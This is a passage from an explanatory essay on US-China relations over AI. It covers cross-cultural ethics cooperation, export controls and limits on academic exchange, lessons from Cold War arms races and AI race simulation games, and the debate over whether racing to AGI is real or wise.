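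Something similar may be possible with Confucian thought. Gabbott cites Joseph Chan of the University of Hong Kong, who argues that Confucianism can support several universal human rights. Confucian writers stress a person's obligations to the community, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights also says that everyone has duties to the community.

Two philosophers had already found problems with this approach. Pak-Hang Wong argued that norms everyone can accept may be too thin to have any moral content. Johnny Søraker acknowledged that such agreements might be fragile, because nothing substantial holds them together. The authors replied that a norm should be more robust when several traditions support it, since it does not depend on any one of them. They excluded agreements that one culture had forced on another or that the parties had reached for reasons with little moral content.

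Their reply works as long as the different reasons lead to the same conduct. In the medical example, suppose a test reveals a dangerous fault in a system already running in state hospitals. A government that cares about patients' rights has reason to publish the result, whereas one that fears unrest has reason to hide it. The two could avoid this by making the rule require publication, but only if they thought of it beforehand and both accepted it. Disagreement about reasons therefore does least harm when a rule is specific and covers the hard cases.

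The authors cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons to show that states can make important agreements without sharing an ethical outlook. The treaty does show this, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it. It is therefore a poor precedent for the United States and China, which would both have to give up something they have or hope to get.

### Surveillance and state power

A sceptic could say that Chinese and Western documents on AI ethics agree only because their words are vague. The Beijing AI Principles, which BAAI published in 2019, include a call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", which a European committee could also have written. Yet the Chinese authorities were using AI to track the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and the paper's authors themselves listed this among the causes of mistrust. Gabbott, who is sympathetic to the paper, thinks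 the surveillance of minorities shows that China is far from putting the Beijing principles fully into practice.

Another example is the word "ban" in the debate over autonomous weapons. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in battle but not on developing or producing them, while some campaigners used the same word to mean preventing such weapons from existing. A treaty that let both sides build the weapons if they promised never to use them would do little to reassure either side in a crisis.

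The authors conceded much of this. They wrote that countries may interpret the same principle differently, and that researchers should look at what each country does when privacy conflicts with something else it values, such as security. They expected deep disagreements to persist over the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and over how closely civilian, private and military institutions work together. They answered that clearing up misunderstandings would show where the real conflicts lay, so that people could cooperate on the rest.

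This is a good answer to the claim that disagreement about surveillance rules out all cooperation, since two governments can disagree about policing and still both want to prevent accidents with military AI. It is less convincing on the problem of trust. Western officials who distrust Beijing over its treatment of the Uighurs have not misunderstood anything, and a more accurate account of the surveillance might deepen their distrust. The authors' optimism is most justified for agreements that do not limit how a government treats its own citizens and that each side can verify without trusting the other.

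### What universities could do

The paper also discusses practical obstacles, such as language, distance, immigration rules and the dominance of English in scientific publishing. The authors thought academics were well placed to work on these because they can talk more openly across borders than people in industry or government. They also argued that two academics can work together even if each strongly criticises the other's government. They made four main recommendations.

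| Recommendation | Obstacle it addresses | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research on AI ethics and governance | Untested assumptions about other people's values | Comparing the futures with AI that different cultures hope for and fear |
| Translation of important papers and policies | Few Western researchers read Chinese | Jeff Ding's English versions of Chinese documents on AI |
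| Holding major conferences on different continents in turn | Travel costs and visa limits | A leading machine-learning conference, ICML, met in Beijing in 2014 |
| Exchanges for doctoral students and recent graduates | Few working relationships early in a career | A new fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China centre |

They also endorsed proposals for simpler and faster visas, and asked governments to include people who work on ethics and governance as well as engineers.

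The authors followed some of their own advice. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh launched a series of translations, according to CSER, and the joint workshops continued. CFI organised one in December 2021 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Tsinghua University and an international network on AI and development, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-chaired the next in December 2022, and CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes the workshops as building on the 2020 paper.

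The 2022 speakers included a Brazilian diplomat, the chairman of Russia's commission on AI ethics and researchers from South Africa and New Zealand, which was the kind of breadth the authors had wanted. The panel discussed which values countries share, which uses of AI are especially risky and how to build an inclusive network, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. Discussing such broad questions can help people get to know one another, but agreement on a rule would have required something narrower, such as a draft standard that participants could accept or reject clause by clause.

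### The Pugwash precedent

Workshops of this kind affect policy only if governments eventually listen. The authors acknowledged that powerful states and companies might have little reason to cooperate, but cited cases in which experts had influenced them. During the Cold War, arms-control specialists helped American and Soviet officials reach a shared understanding of the nuclear problem. Ecologists helped governments coordinate the protection of the ozone layer. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

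The Google case shows that employees can change what one company does in a country that allows public protest. The paper also cites the European Commission's plans for regulation and the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI as recent successes. None of the three involved a Chinese company or ministry changing course, which would have supported the argument most.

In a later interview with Gabbott, Ó hÉigeartaigh offered another precedent, the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists have met to discuss nuclear weapons since 1957. He said American and Soviet scientists kept sharing their views there even when cooperation between their governments "seemed very far away".

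Pugwash is good evidence that scientists from hostile countries can keep talking. It is harder to say how much the talks changed, because both governments had their own reasons to limit nuclear weapons. The comparison with AI also has a weakness, because a modern Pugwash made up of professors would leave out many of the people whose decisions matter most. Many of the nuclear scientists had worked on the weapons or advised their governments about them, whereas much of the most advanced knowledge about AI belongs to companies that keep their methods secret. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself told Gabbott that if there is a race, it is between American technology companies.

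Academics in the two countries did have plenty of contact to build on. Gabbott cites Stanford University's 2022 AI Index, which found that American and Chinese researchers co-wrote more AI articles than researchers from any other two countries, although the number had fallen as relations worsened. She also cites a 2021 survey of nearly 2,000 scientists, in which more than 42% of those of Chinese descent in the United States said they felt racially profiled by the American government.

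### BAAI on the Entity List

Five years after the paper appeared, the US government added Zeng's institution, BAAI, to the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply the foreign organisations on this Commerce Department list with certain American goods, software or technology. BAAI is one of 12 organisations in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), which took effect on 25 March 2025.

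The bureau said that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired, and tried to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. It did not say which of them had done what, and it published no evidence. Under the rules, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation threatens American interests. An interdepartmental committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Licence applications for BAAI now face a presumption of denial.

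BAAI said it was shocked that the US government had listed a private, non-profit scientific institution, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), in the state-run *China Daily*, reported that BAAI also said it had released about 200 models, made its research public and taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. This openness does not refute the accusation, because an army can download an open model as easily as anyone else. Without the evidence, an outsider cannot tell whether BAAI worked for the Chinese military or merely produced things the military could use.

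Exporters can still apply for licences, and the listing does not forbid foreign academics from meeting BAAI's staff or discussing published research. But it makes sharing American equipment, software or unpublished technical knowledge legally risky, and a cautious university may avoid the institution altogether. The dispute is also partly about how closely civilian and military institutions work together, which is one of the deep disagreements that the authors had expected to last and that better translation would not have settled.

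### Restrictions on academic exchange

In 2026 American agencies went much further than export controls. On 8 July the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American research, announced that it would no longer fund work with organisations on 12 government lists. Senior researchers on its projects would also have to give up posts at those organisations and refuse research support from them, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The foundation planned to apply the policy from 1 October, according to the University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities*.

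The foundation had tried to weigh the risks of each collaboration against its benefits. The new policy abandons that attempt and covers nearly all Chinese research institutions, according to a *Science* report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors had wanted academics to work together despite criticisms of each other's governments, but the policy would take that choice away from American scientists who depend on the foundation.

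In August the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign research ties or risk losing federal money. The audits led to more than 80 actions to end relationships, according to The Korea Times' *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (2026). Virginia Tech, for example, had already stopped admitting students to a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University but had planned to let those enrolled continue until 2029. It will now end the programme after the current academic year.

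Some universities cut ties that the rules did not require them to. In its announcement, the Pentagon counted "precautionary terminations" involving organisations not on its list, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*. The list may also grow. In October, a Republican lawmaker asked the Pentagon to add 58 Chinese schools and 62 laboratories, some of which work on AI, according to Reuters' *China says US should stop discriminatory measures against Chinese research institutions*. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of forcing American institutions to take sides.

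American officials have a serious reason for these policies. If Chinese universities pass useful results to the Chinese military, American taxpayers may be helping to fund weapons that threaten American troops. But a ban on nearly all Chinese institutions also stops joint work with little military value, including much of what the 2020 paper recommended. These rules don't apply directly to a British university such as Cambridge, so its researchers may find it easier than Americans to maintain contacts like Ó hÉigeartaigh's role at the Shanghai conference.

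A dispute at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, tested the authors' hope that scientists could avoid such quarrels. In March 2026 the organisers told researchers they could not accept papers from institutions under American sanctions. The China Association for Science and Technology responded by refusing to fund travel to the conference, according to Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities*. The China Computer Federation asked researchers not to submit papers or provide services to NeurIPS, according to the state-run Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy*.

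The organisers then apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. They had meant to apply only a narrower list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). The problem arose even though the 2026 meeting was due to take place in Sydney, as The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* notes, because the foundation that runs it is in California and has to obey American law. Moving a conference can help with visas and travel costs, as the authors said in 2020, but the organisers are still bound by their own country's laws.

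The quarrel supports the paper's claim that misunderstandings can damage trust, but it also shows that correcting them may do little to restore it. The organisers reversed the policy within four days, yet some Chinese scientists still turned down invitations to help oversee peer review, perhaps because they expected the next restriction to be deliberate.

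## 2020–2024: Lessons from arms-race history, simulation games and racial stereotypes

The 2020 paper dealt mostly with how Americans and Chinese misread each other's values. Governments also misread what their rivals are building. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, and Christian Ruhl warned American officials about this in *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). They argued that the United States had twice rushed to build a terrible weapon because it feared a rival programme that turned out to be tiny or non-existent, and that talk of an "AI gap" with China might lead it to do so again.

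Belfield had told the same stories at greater length earlier that year in *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022), an essay for people who work on AI risk. He relied mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and on the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation in the late 1950s. He described four cases in which one side armed itself against a threat it had greatly overestimated.

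| Period | What one side feared | What the other side had | What the first side did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1945 | A German atomic bomb | No serious bomb programme after June 1942 | The US built the bomb, spending 0.4% of GDP on it in the peak year |
| 1954–1957 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers | 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and only 93 ever built | The US expanded its bomber fleet to more than 2,500 |
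| 1957–1961 | Hundreds of Soviet long-range missiles | Four, by Ellsberg's account | The US kept building missiles after it learned the truth |
| 1970s | A secret American germ-weapons programme | None, since President Nixon had ended it | The Soviet Union ran the largest such programme in history |

### The German bomb

The physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge American work on chain reactions. German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom, and Szilárd feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Roosevelt approved an atomic programme in October 1941.

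In June 1942 the Germans decided against a full-scale programme of their own. Albert Speer, the armaments chief, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany also needed the workers and raw materials elsewhere. The Americans did not know this and pressed on. In the autumn of 1944 a British colleague told Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, that there was no German bomb to deter. Rotblat resigned, and according to Ellsberg he was the only scientist to do so. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him telling the others why. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped its two bombs on Japan that August.

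When Roosevelt approved the programme, the Germans had not yet decided against theirs, so nobody in Washington could have known that there was no race. Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to begin. The clearer mistake came in 1944, when almost everyone stayed although the original reason for the project had gone. The case is therefore better evidence about stopping a crash programme than about starting one. A government that began an AGI project out of a reasonable fear of China might well continue after learning that the fear was mistaken, because it would have laboratories, budgets and careers to protect.

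### The missile gap

The Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) successfully in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite that October. In November the Gaither Report, which a panel of experts wrote for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". By the summer of 1958, as Ellsberg recalled, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1961 at the latest. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the country unable to strike back.

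According to Ellsberg, new intelligence in 1961 indicated that the Soviet Union had "exactly four" ICBMs, compared with about 40 for the United States. A since-declassified American estimate from September 1961 gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers, so Ellsberg's figure may be too precise, but the United States was ahead on either count. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged the earlier overestimate by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The American programme did not slow after the correction, and it had produced more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1967.

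Belfield thinks the false alarm brought ICBMs forward by around five years. This may be an overestimate, because by his own timeline the Americans had already tried and failed to launch an ICBM in June 1957, two months before the Soviet success and five months before the Gaither Report. Fear of a missile gap can't have started the American programme, though it probably made a large programme easier to fund.

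The Soviets also had a real lead in testing, since the first fully successful American test came 15 months after theirs. American analysts wrongly assumed that a country that could build a few missiles must be building hundreds. People who take DeepSeek's R1 as proof of a national AGI programme make a similar assumption.

Better information does not always calm a rivalry. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, showed in a speech that Washington knew it was ahead. Belfield, following Ellsberg, suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Nine days after the speech, the Soviets carried out the largest nuclear test in history. Belfield treats the test as a response to the speech, but this is doubtful because Khrushchev had announced it before Gilpatric spoke.

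The biological weapons case is more instructive for AI. Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States was giving up these weapons, and it did so. Soviet leaders still assumed the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty, which provided for no inspections. A government that is not racing may therefore have to let its rival verify that it isn't.

### When the rival really was building

There have also been many justified alarms. German rearmament in the 1930s led to build-ups in Britain and the United States that CEPA, a Washington think tank on European security, calls last-minute. Dismissing reports of German factories as arms-race hysteria would have been a serious mistake.

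American intelligence also underestimated the Soviet atomic programme. It expected the Soviets to take about a decade to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with a great deal of help from spies. Later that year Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists were already working on one, and they tested a thermonuclear device in 1953.

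China provides a more recent example. In *Arms Racing Under Nuclear Tripolarity*, Matthew Kroenig (2022) of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, cited a Pentagon estimate that China would quintuple its nuclear arsenal to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Pentagon has overestimated rivals before, but nobody seriously doubts that China is expanding its arsenal. The expansion shows that the Chinese government will undertake a large and costly military programme when it sees a reason to, though not what it intends to do about AGI.

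Belfield mentioned some of these counter-cases only briefly, and readers of his essay objected that he had chosen examples to suit his conclusion. He replied that he wanted to give people a cautionary tale that would prompt them to check. He said he had not tried to find out whether governments more often race by mistake or fail to race by mistake, but he suspected that overestimates were more common, since military planners tend towards paranoia and the arms industry gains from alarm. That is plausible, but establishing it would take a much larger and less selective set of cases.

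Another reader pointed out that whether a sprint is wise depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Suppose a government rates the harm of a rival's victory at 100 and thinks that a crash programme, with drawbacks rated at 5, would prevent it. The programme is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is racing exceeds 5%. Szilárd's mistake is easy to forgive because he was in roughly this position in 1939.

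With AGI, the crash programme might itself cause a disaster, as in the 2013 race model. If that danger raises the harm from a crash programme from 5 to 40, the chance that the rival is racing must exceed 40% for the programme to make sense. People who agree about what China is doing may therefore disagree about whether to race it, because they disagree about how dangerous AGI would be in anyone's hands.

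Belfield advised AI researchers to look for hard evidence that a rival is sprinting, such as leading scientists who stop publishing, unusual use of compute or a jump in government spending. He also told them to be wary of secrecy. In the 1950s the US Army and Navy doubted the missile gap, but the Air Force's view prevailed, and officials classified the 1961 intelligence above "top secret". Ellsberg came to think that his access to secret estimates had misled him. He and a colleague were so sure war was coming that they did not join RAND's generous pension scheme. Belfield had heard people in AI safety give the same reason for not saving for retirement.

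Evidence about AI is harder to get than evidence about missiles. CEPA notes that officials in earlier arms races could count battleships or bombs to see who was ahead. AI progress is also relatively easy to fake, according to the engineer Missy Cummings, whom Belfield and Ruhl cite, so a country might exhaust itself trying to match capabilities that do not exist. The difficulty of getting evidence could also hide a real programme. Belfield and Ruhl reassured readers in 2022 that America and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent. That fairly described who had the means to win a race at the time, but it did not show whether China was trying to win one.

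### Role-playing the race

Other Cambridge researchers used role-play to study how a race might unfold. In 2017, Shahar Avin of CSER took part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI. The scenario ended badly for the world, and Avin developed the exercise into a game called *Intelligence Rising*. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reported that he and his colleagues had held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 players.

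A session of CSER's *Intelligence Rising* now takes about four hours and usually has four to twelve players. They form teams representing the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each round covers two years. The teams negotiate, then each chooses up to two policies, from a new tax to a naval blockade, and divides its research effort among AI projects. Teams choose without knowing the others' choices and can keep their own secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, often with dice, and describes the new state of the world. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a team that builds it must roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

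*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Governments usually reacted too slowly to keep up with the companies. American companies often deceived their own government, while players on the Chinese side tended to act as a single team. Theft of AI secrets was among the most common events. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

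In almost every game, facilitators told the winning team that it could delay using its AI because of safety concerns. No team did, even though many players already knew about those concerns. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and usually at least one party broke it.

If real governments behaved like this, a country that pulled ahead could expect an attack, so a larger lead would not make it safe. That would weaken the case for racing, but the broken agreements would equally weaken the Cambridge researchers' case that cooperation is more achievable than people assume.

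The games are weak evidence about real governments, however, partly because their rules determined much of the outcome. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also deliberately made AI progress fast and gave each team victory conditions. When teams made an agreement, the facilitator could privately ask each one whether it wanted to cheat. Sessions also have to end after a few hours, so a team that delays its AI in the last round gives up its chance of winning and never sees the benefit of waiting.

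The choice of players matters just as much. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 in other countries (none in China) and 8 entirely online. The facilitators noticed that players, who were mostly American or European, were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. They also observed that players representing China took safety at least as seriously as those representing America. This reflects how educated Westerners interested in AI imagine Beijing would act, which may be quite different from how it would act in reality.

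No one outside the team checked the findings. The three facilitators designed and ran the game, interpreted the results and helped write the paper, which acknowledges all this. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games and mostly reported patterns in phrases such as "quite a few" rather than counts.

Avin and colleagues had some reason to think role-play could help with prediction. They cited experiments in which people who acted out a conflict together predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine the other side's point of view. But researchers scored those predictions against conflicts that had already happened, which no one can do for a race to AGI.

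The game is more useful for suggesting possibilities that planners may have overlooked, such as an attack by the losing side. Comparing it with other games would show which patterns depend on the rules. RAND has run hundreds of simulations of crises involving advanced AI for policymakers and industry leaders, according to *"Day After" AGI Games*. If games with different designers and players kept producing the same broken agreements, the finding would deserve more weight.

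The work is also in tension with Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 warning. In their recommendations, Gruetzemacher and colleagues quote Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world and suggest that decision-makers might benefit from considering it. They add that extreme measures are hard to rule out, given what people believe to be at stake, and they want governments to explore nationalising AI companies in advance. Four of the games were for AI companies, so people who build these systems have spent an afternoon playing out a race between America and China. This may have made them more cautious or made a race seem more natural.

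### Racial stereotypes and the race narrative

Kerry McInerney, also at Cambridge, argues in *Yellow Techno-Peril* (*Big Data & Society*, 2024) that Americans easily believe the story of a race with China because it draws on much older racial fears of East Asia. Her title refers to the "yellow peril", a phrase that Europeans and Americans used from the late nineteenth century for the idea that Asian peoples would overwhelm the West. Her subtitle refers to the "clash of civilizations", the political scientist Samuel Huntington's theory that the main conflicts after the Cold War would be between cultures. In an earlier essay, *How does AI reproduce and reinvent old nationalist projects?*, McInerney said that she criticised arms-race rhetoric without meaning to defend AI policies.

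At least one senior American official has openly described the rivalry with China in racial terms. Kiron Skinner, the State Department official who called it a fight with a different civilisation in 2019, said on the same occasion that China would be America's first great-power competitor that was "not Caucasian". Her claim overlooked Japan, which fought the United States for nearly four years. To show that such ideas are widespread, a researcher would have to count how often they appear across speeches and policy documents, including those that don't contain them.

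Even a large collection of quotations would not show whether racial fear is what makes the race narrative persuasive. The missile gap is a problem for that explanation, because Americans greatly overestimated Soviet strength even though the Soviet Union's leaders were white Europeans. Evidently people can exaggerate a rival's strength without racial stereotypes.

The American reaction to Japan in the 1980s is better evidence for McInerney's view. In 1982 the Japanese government launched its Fifth Generation project to build advanced computers for AI. This alarmed Washington, and in 1983 the Pentagon began a large AI programme. The Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without achieving its most ambitious goals. Japan was an American ally, so military hostility cannot explain the alarm. But Japanese companies were beating American ones in cars and memory chips, which gave Americans an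 ordinary commercial reason to worry.

A survey experiment could separate these explanations better than history can. Researchers could show people identical reports of a foreign AI programme, changing only the country to, say, China, Russia, Japan or an allied European country. If people found the Chinese programme more threatening than the Russian one, and the Japanese programme more threatening than the European one, racial stereotypes would be a likely cause.

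McInerney's argument is useful for identifying which evidence to distrust, but it would not show whether China is racing, because a belief can appeal to people for bad reasons and still be true. Claims that rest on the supposed character of the Chinese, such as the idea that they all serve the state's long-term plan, need independent support. Satellite photographs and budget figures do not depend on such stereotypes, although prejudice can still affect how people interpret them.

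Stereotypes can also make people underestimate a rival. Someone who believes that Chinese engineers can only copy will expect export controls to work better than they do, and will be shocked by a model as good as R1.

Suspicion of Chinese people can also damage America's position in AI. Belfield and Ruhl counted it as an American strength that more than 85% of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intend to stay, and do. A commenter on their article objected that the students might be spies. Some espionage does take place, but treating every Chinese student as a suspect would encourage talented researchers to return to China.

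## 2024–2025: The argument for racing to AGI and the reply that the race is a fiction

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing to AGI in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about the coming decade of AI. In the chapter on geopolitics, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its owner "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival was at stake. This argument does not depend on racial fears or on an inflated estimate of what China has already built. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a more hopeful version in October 2024 in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace".

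### The case for racing

The argument has five premises.

1. AGI is probably only a few years away.
2. Once AI can do AI research, it may improve itself very quickly.
3. The first country to have such AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. The world would be much worse off if that country were an authoritarian one.
5. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to spend time on safety.

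If all five are true, the United States has strong reason to get there first, and by as wide a margin as it can.

Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields could arrive "as early as 2026". Both men had first-hand knowledge of the technology, though Amodei also needed to raise money for his company.

Self-improvement matters to the argument because it could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one country is three months ahead, and AI speeds up research tenfold once it reaches a certain level. The leader reaches that level first and makes 30 months' worth of ordinary progress before its rival reaches it. If each improvement also speeds up the next, the gap keeps growing. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, found this reasoning in several places.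 Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and Anthropic told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

A lead in research has to become military power before anyone can use it to dominate the world. Aschenbrenner expected superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could produce thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. The interceptors matter because no American lead would be decisive while China could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. He believed the leader's advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents".

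Advocates of racing think second place would be so bad because they fear an authoritarian victor. Aschenbrenner worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further in an essay against AI safety regulation, calling Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI", as Transformer reports.

The premise about safety makes the argument attractive to people who are afraid of AI itself. Aschenbrenner thought a close race would be the most dangerous situation, because each side would abandon caution for fear of the other. He thought a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it by pausing to work on alignment, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend. Armstrong and his colleagues' 2013 model partly supports this, since a leader who is further ahead in the model can take more care without being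 overtaken.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to offer China a deal once it was clearly going to win the race. The United States would stay out of China's internal affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept rules to stop the technology spreading. Amodei preferred a coalition of democracies that would offer AI to a widening group of countries in return for supporting its strategy. He hoped the coalition could turn its lead into a durable advantage and create an "eternal 1991". Chinese Communist Party leaders regard the Soviet collapse of 1991 as the fate they must avoid, so the phrase is unlikely to reassure them.

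### The argument in official policy

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. In July 2025, the White House wrote in its AI Action Plan that it was "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite both documents as examples of the view they oppose.

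The two documents have less in common than this suggests. The commission wanted the government to pursue AGI itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke noted in The Wire China that the Trump administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor and cared more about the global position of American technology. Yet the White House wrote in the Action Plan as if it believed in a decisive strategic advantage. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, former senior Pentagon official Colin Kahl criticised the plan for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. He thought neither country could achieve that kind of dominance.

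### A race with one runner

Ó hÉigeartaigh replied to the case for racing in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2025 paper that Springer published in a book in 2026. He did not dismiss superintelligence, and in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called it "plausible" that AI would at some point let the leading country make its advantage permanent. But he objected that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win", and he did not think China was trying to win.

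According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he found no sign of a Chinese race to AGI in public rhetoric or in the public evidence on investment and resources. He concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote this with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. President Trump has boasted of something similar. According to Babic and Wong (2026), he declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it.

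If the evidence holds up, this is a good answer to anyone who says that China is already racing to AGI, but a weaker one to Aschenbrenner, who never said so. *Situational Awareness* describes what China could do "once the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He and Ó hÉigeartaigh largely agree about what Beijing was doing in 2024 but disagree about what might change it. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries that an American sprint would prompt China to start racing, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to be far ahead by the time China took AGI seriously.

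Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that the real race to AGI is among companies, most of them headquartered in the United States. Washington has authority over those companies, so if they are cutting corners to beat one another, American law could make them all slow down at once, without a treaty.

An advocate of racing would answer that a slowdown in America would let Chinese companies catch up. According to the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models have fallen from 12–14 months to roughly two or three. With a gap that small, a six-month pause could put a Chinese company in front even if the Chinese government had no interest in AGI, but a rule that adds two weeks of safety testing would not. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point therefore supports modest domestic regulation better than it supports a long pause by one country.

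His most serious claim is that belief in a national race could be self-fulfilling, because calling AI too powerful to leave to a rival encourages both sides to hurry. There is some evidence of this on the American side. In January 2025 two Axios journalists described private conversations with President Biden's senior officials. The officials also mentioned ethics, misinformation and job losses, but the journalists came away with the impression that they had judged every decision on AI by whether it would keep China from getting ahead. If that is accurate, belief in a race was shaping American decisions as well as speeches, though it does not show that anyone in Beijing changed course as a result.

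Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought it dangerous for some decision-makers to expect superintelligence soon while others regard it as a fantasy. He asked whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had had vastly different ideas of what the bomb could do. If American leaders thought they were a year from superintelligence and Chinese leaders thought the idea was absurd, the Chinese would see no reason to sign an agreement limiting it, and could badly misjudge what the Americans might do to protect their lead. This concern is harder to reconcile with his criticism of race rhetoric, because anyone who persuades Beijing that superintelligence is close also gives it a reason to race. The safest message would probably be about the danger of losing control of superintelligence, which threatens the winner of a race too.

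In *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), Axios went further than Ó hÉigeartaigh, describing the race as "more a convenient fiction" that attracts money and talent and arguing that new methods spread too fast for a lead to matter. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) takes the opposite view. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He is right that the superpowers compete in AI without any agreed limits, but that could be true even if Beijing is not aiming at AGI.

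### Whether going fast is in a country's own interest

This leaves open whether racing would be wise if China did join in. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people confuse whether companies and countries are racing with whether racing serves their interests. People can compete hard even when winning doesn't benefit them. Grace accepts that they are building AI as fast as they can, but doubts that this is their best strategy, even if they care only about themselves.

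Grace's main image is of several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies get one. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city that sees others pulling in horses still does not know whether it wants one. She says this matters because people use the supposed race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications hold only if the incentives really do reward speed.

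The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum tried to work out the incentives to race. They began with the view of racing's advocates, who see a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. They first lowered the payoff when both countries race, because of the dangers of a race. They then lowered the payoff for racing alone, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

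| Version of the payoffs | Neither races | Only your country races | Only the rival races | Both race | Racing backfires if it raises the rival's chance of racing from 20% to more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 80% |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 53% |
| After also doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 30% |

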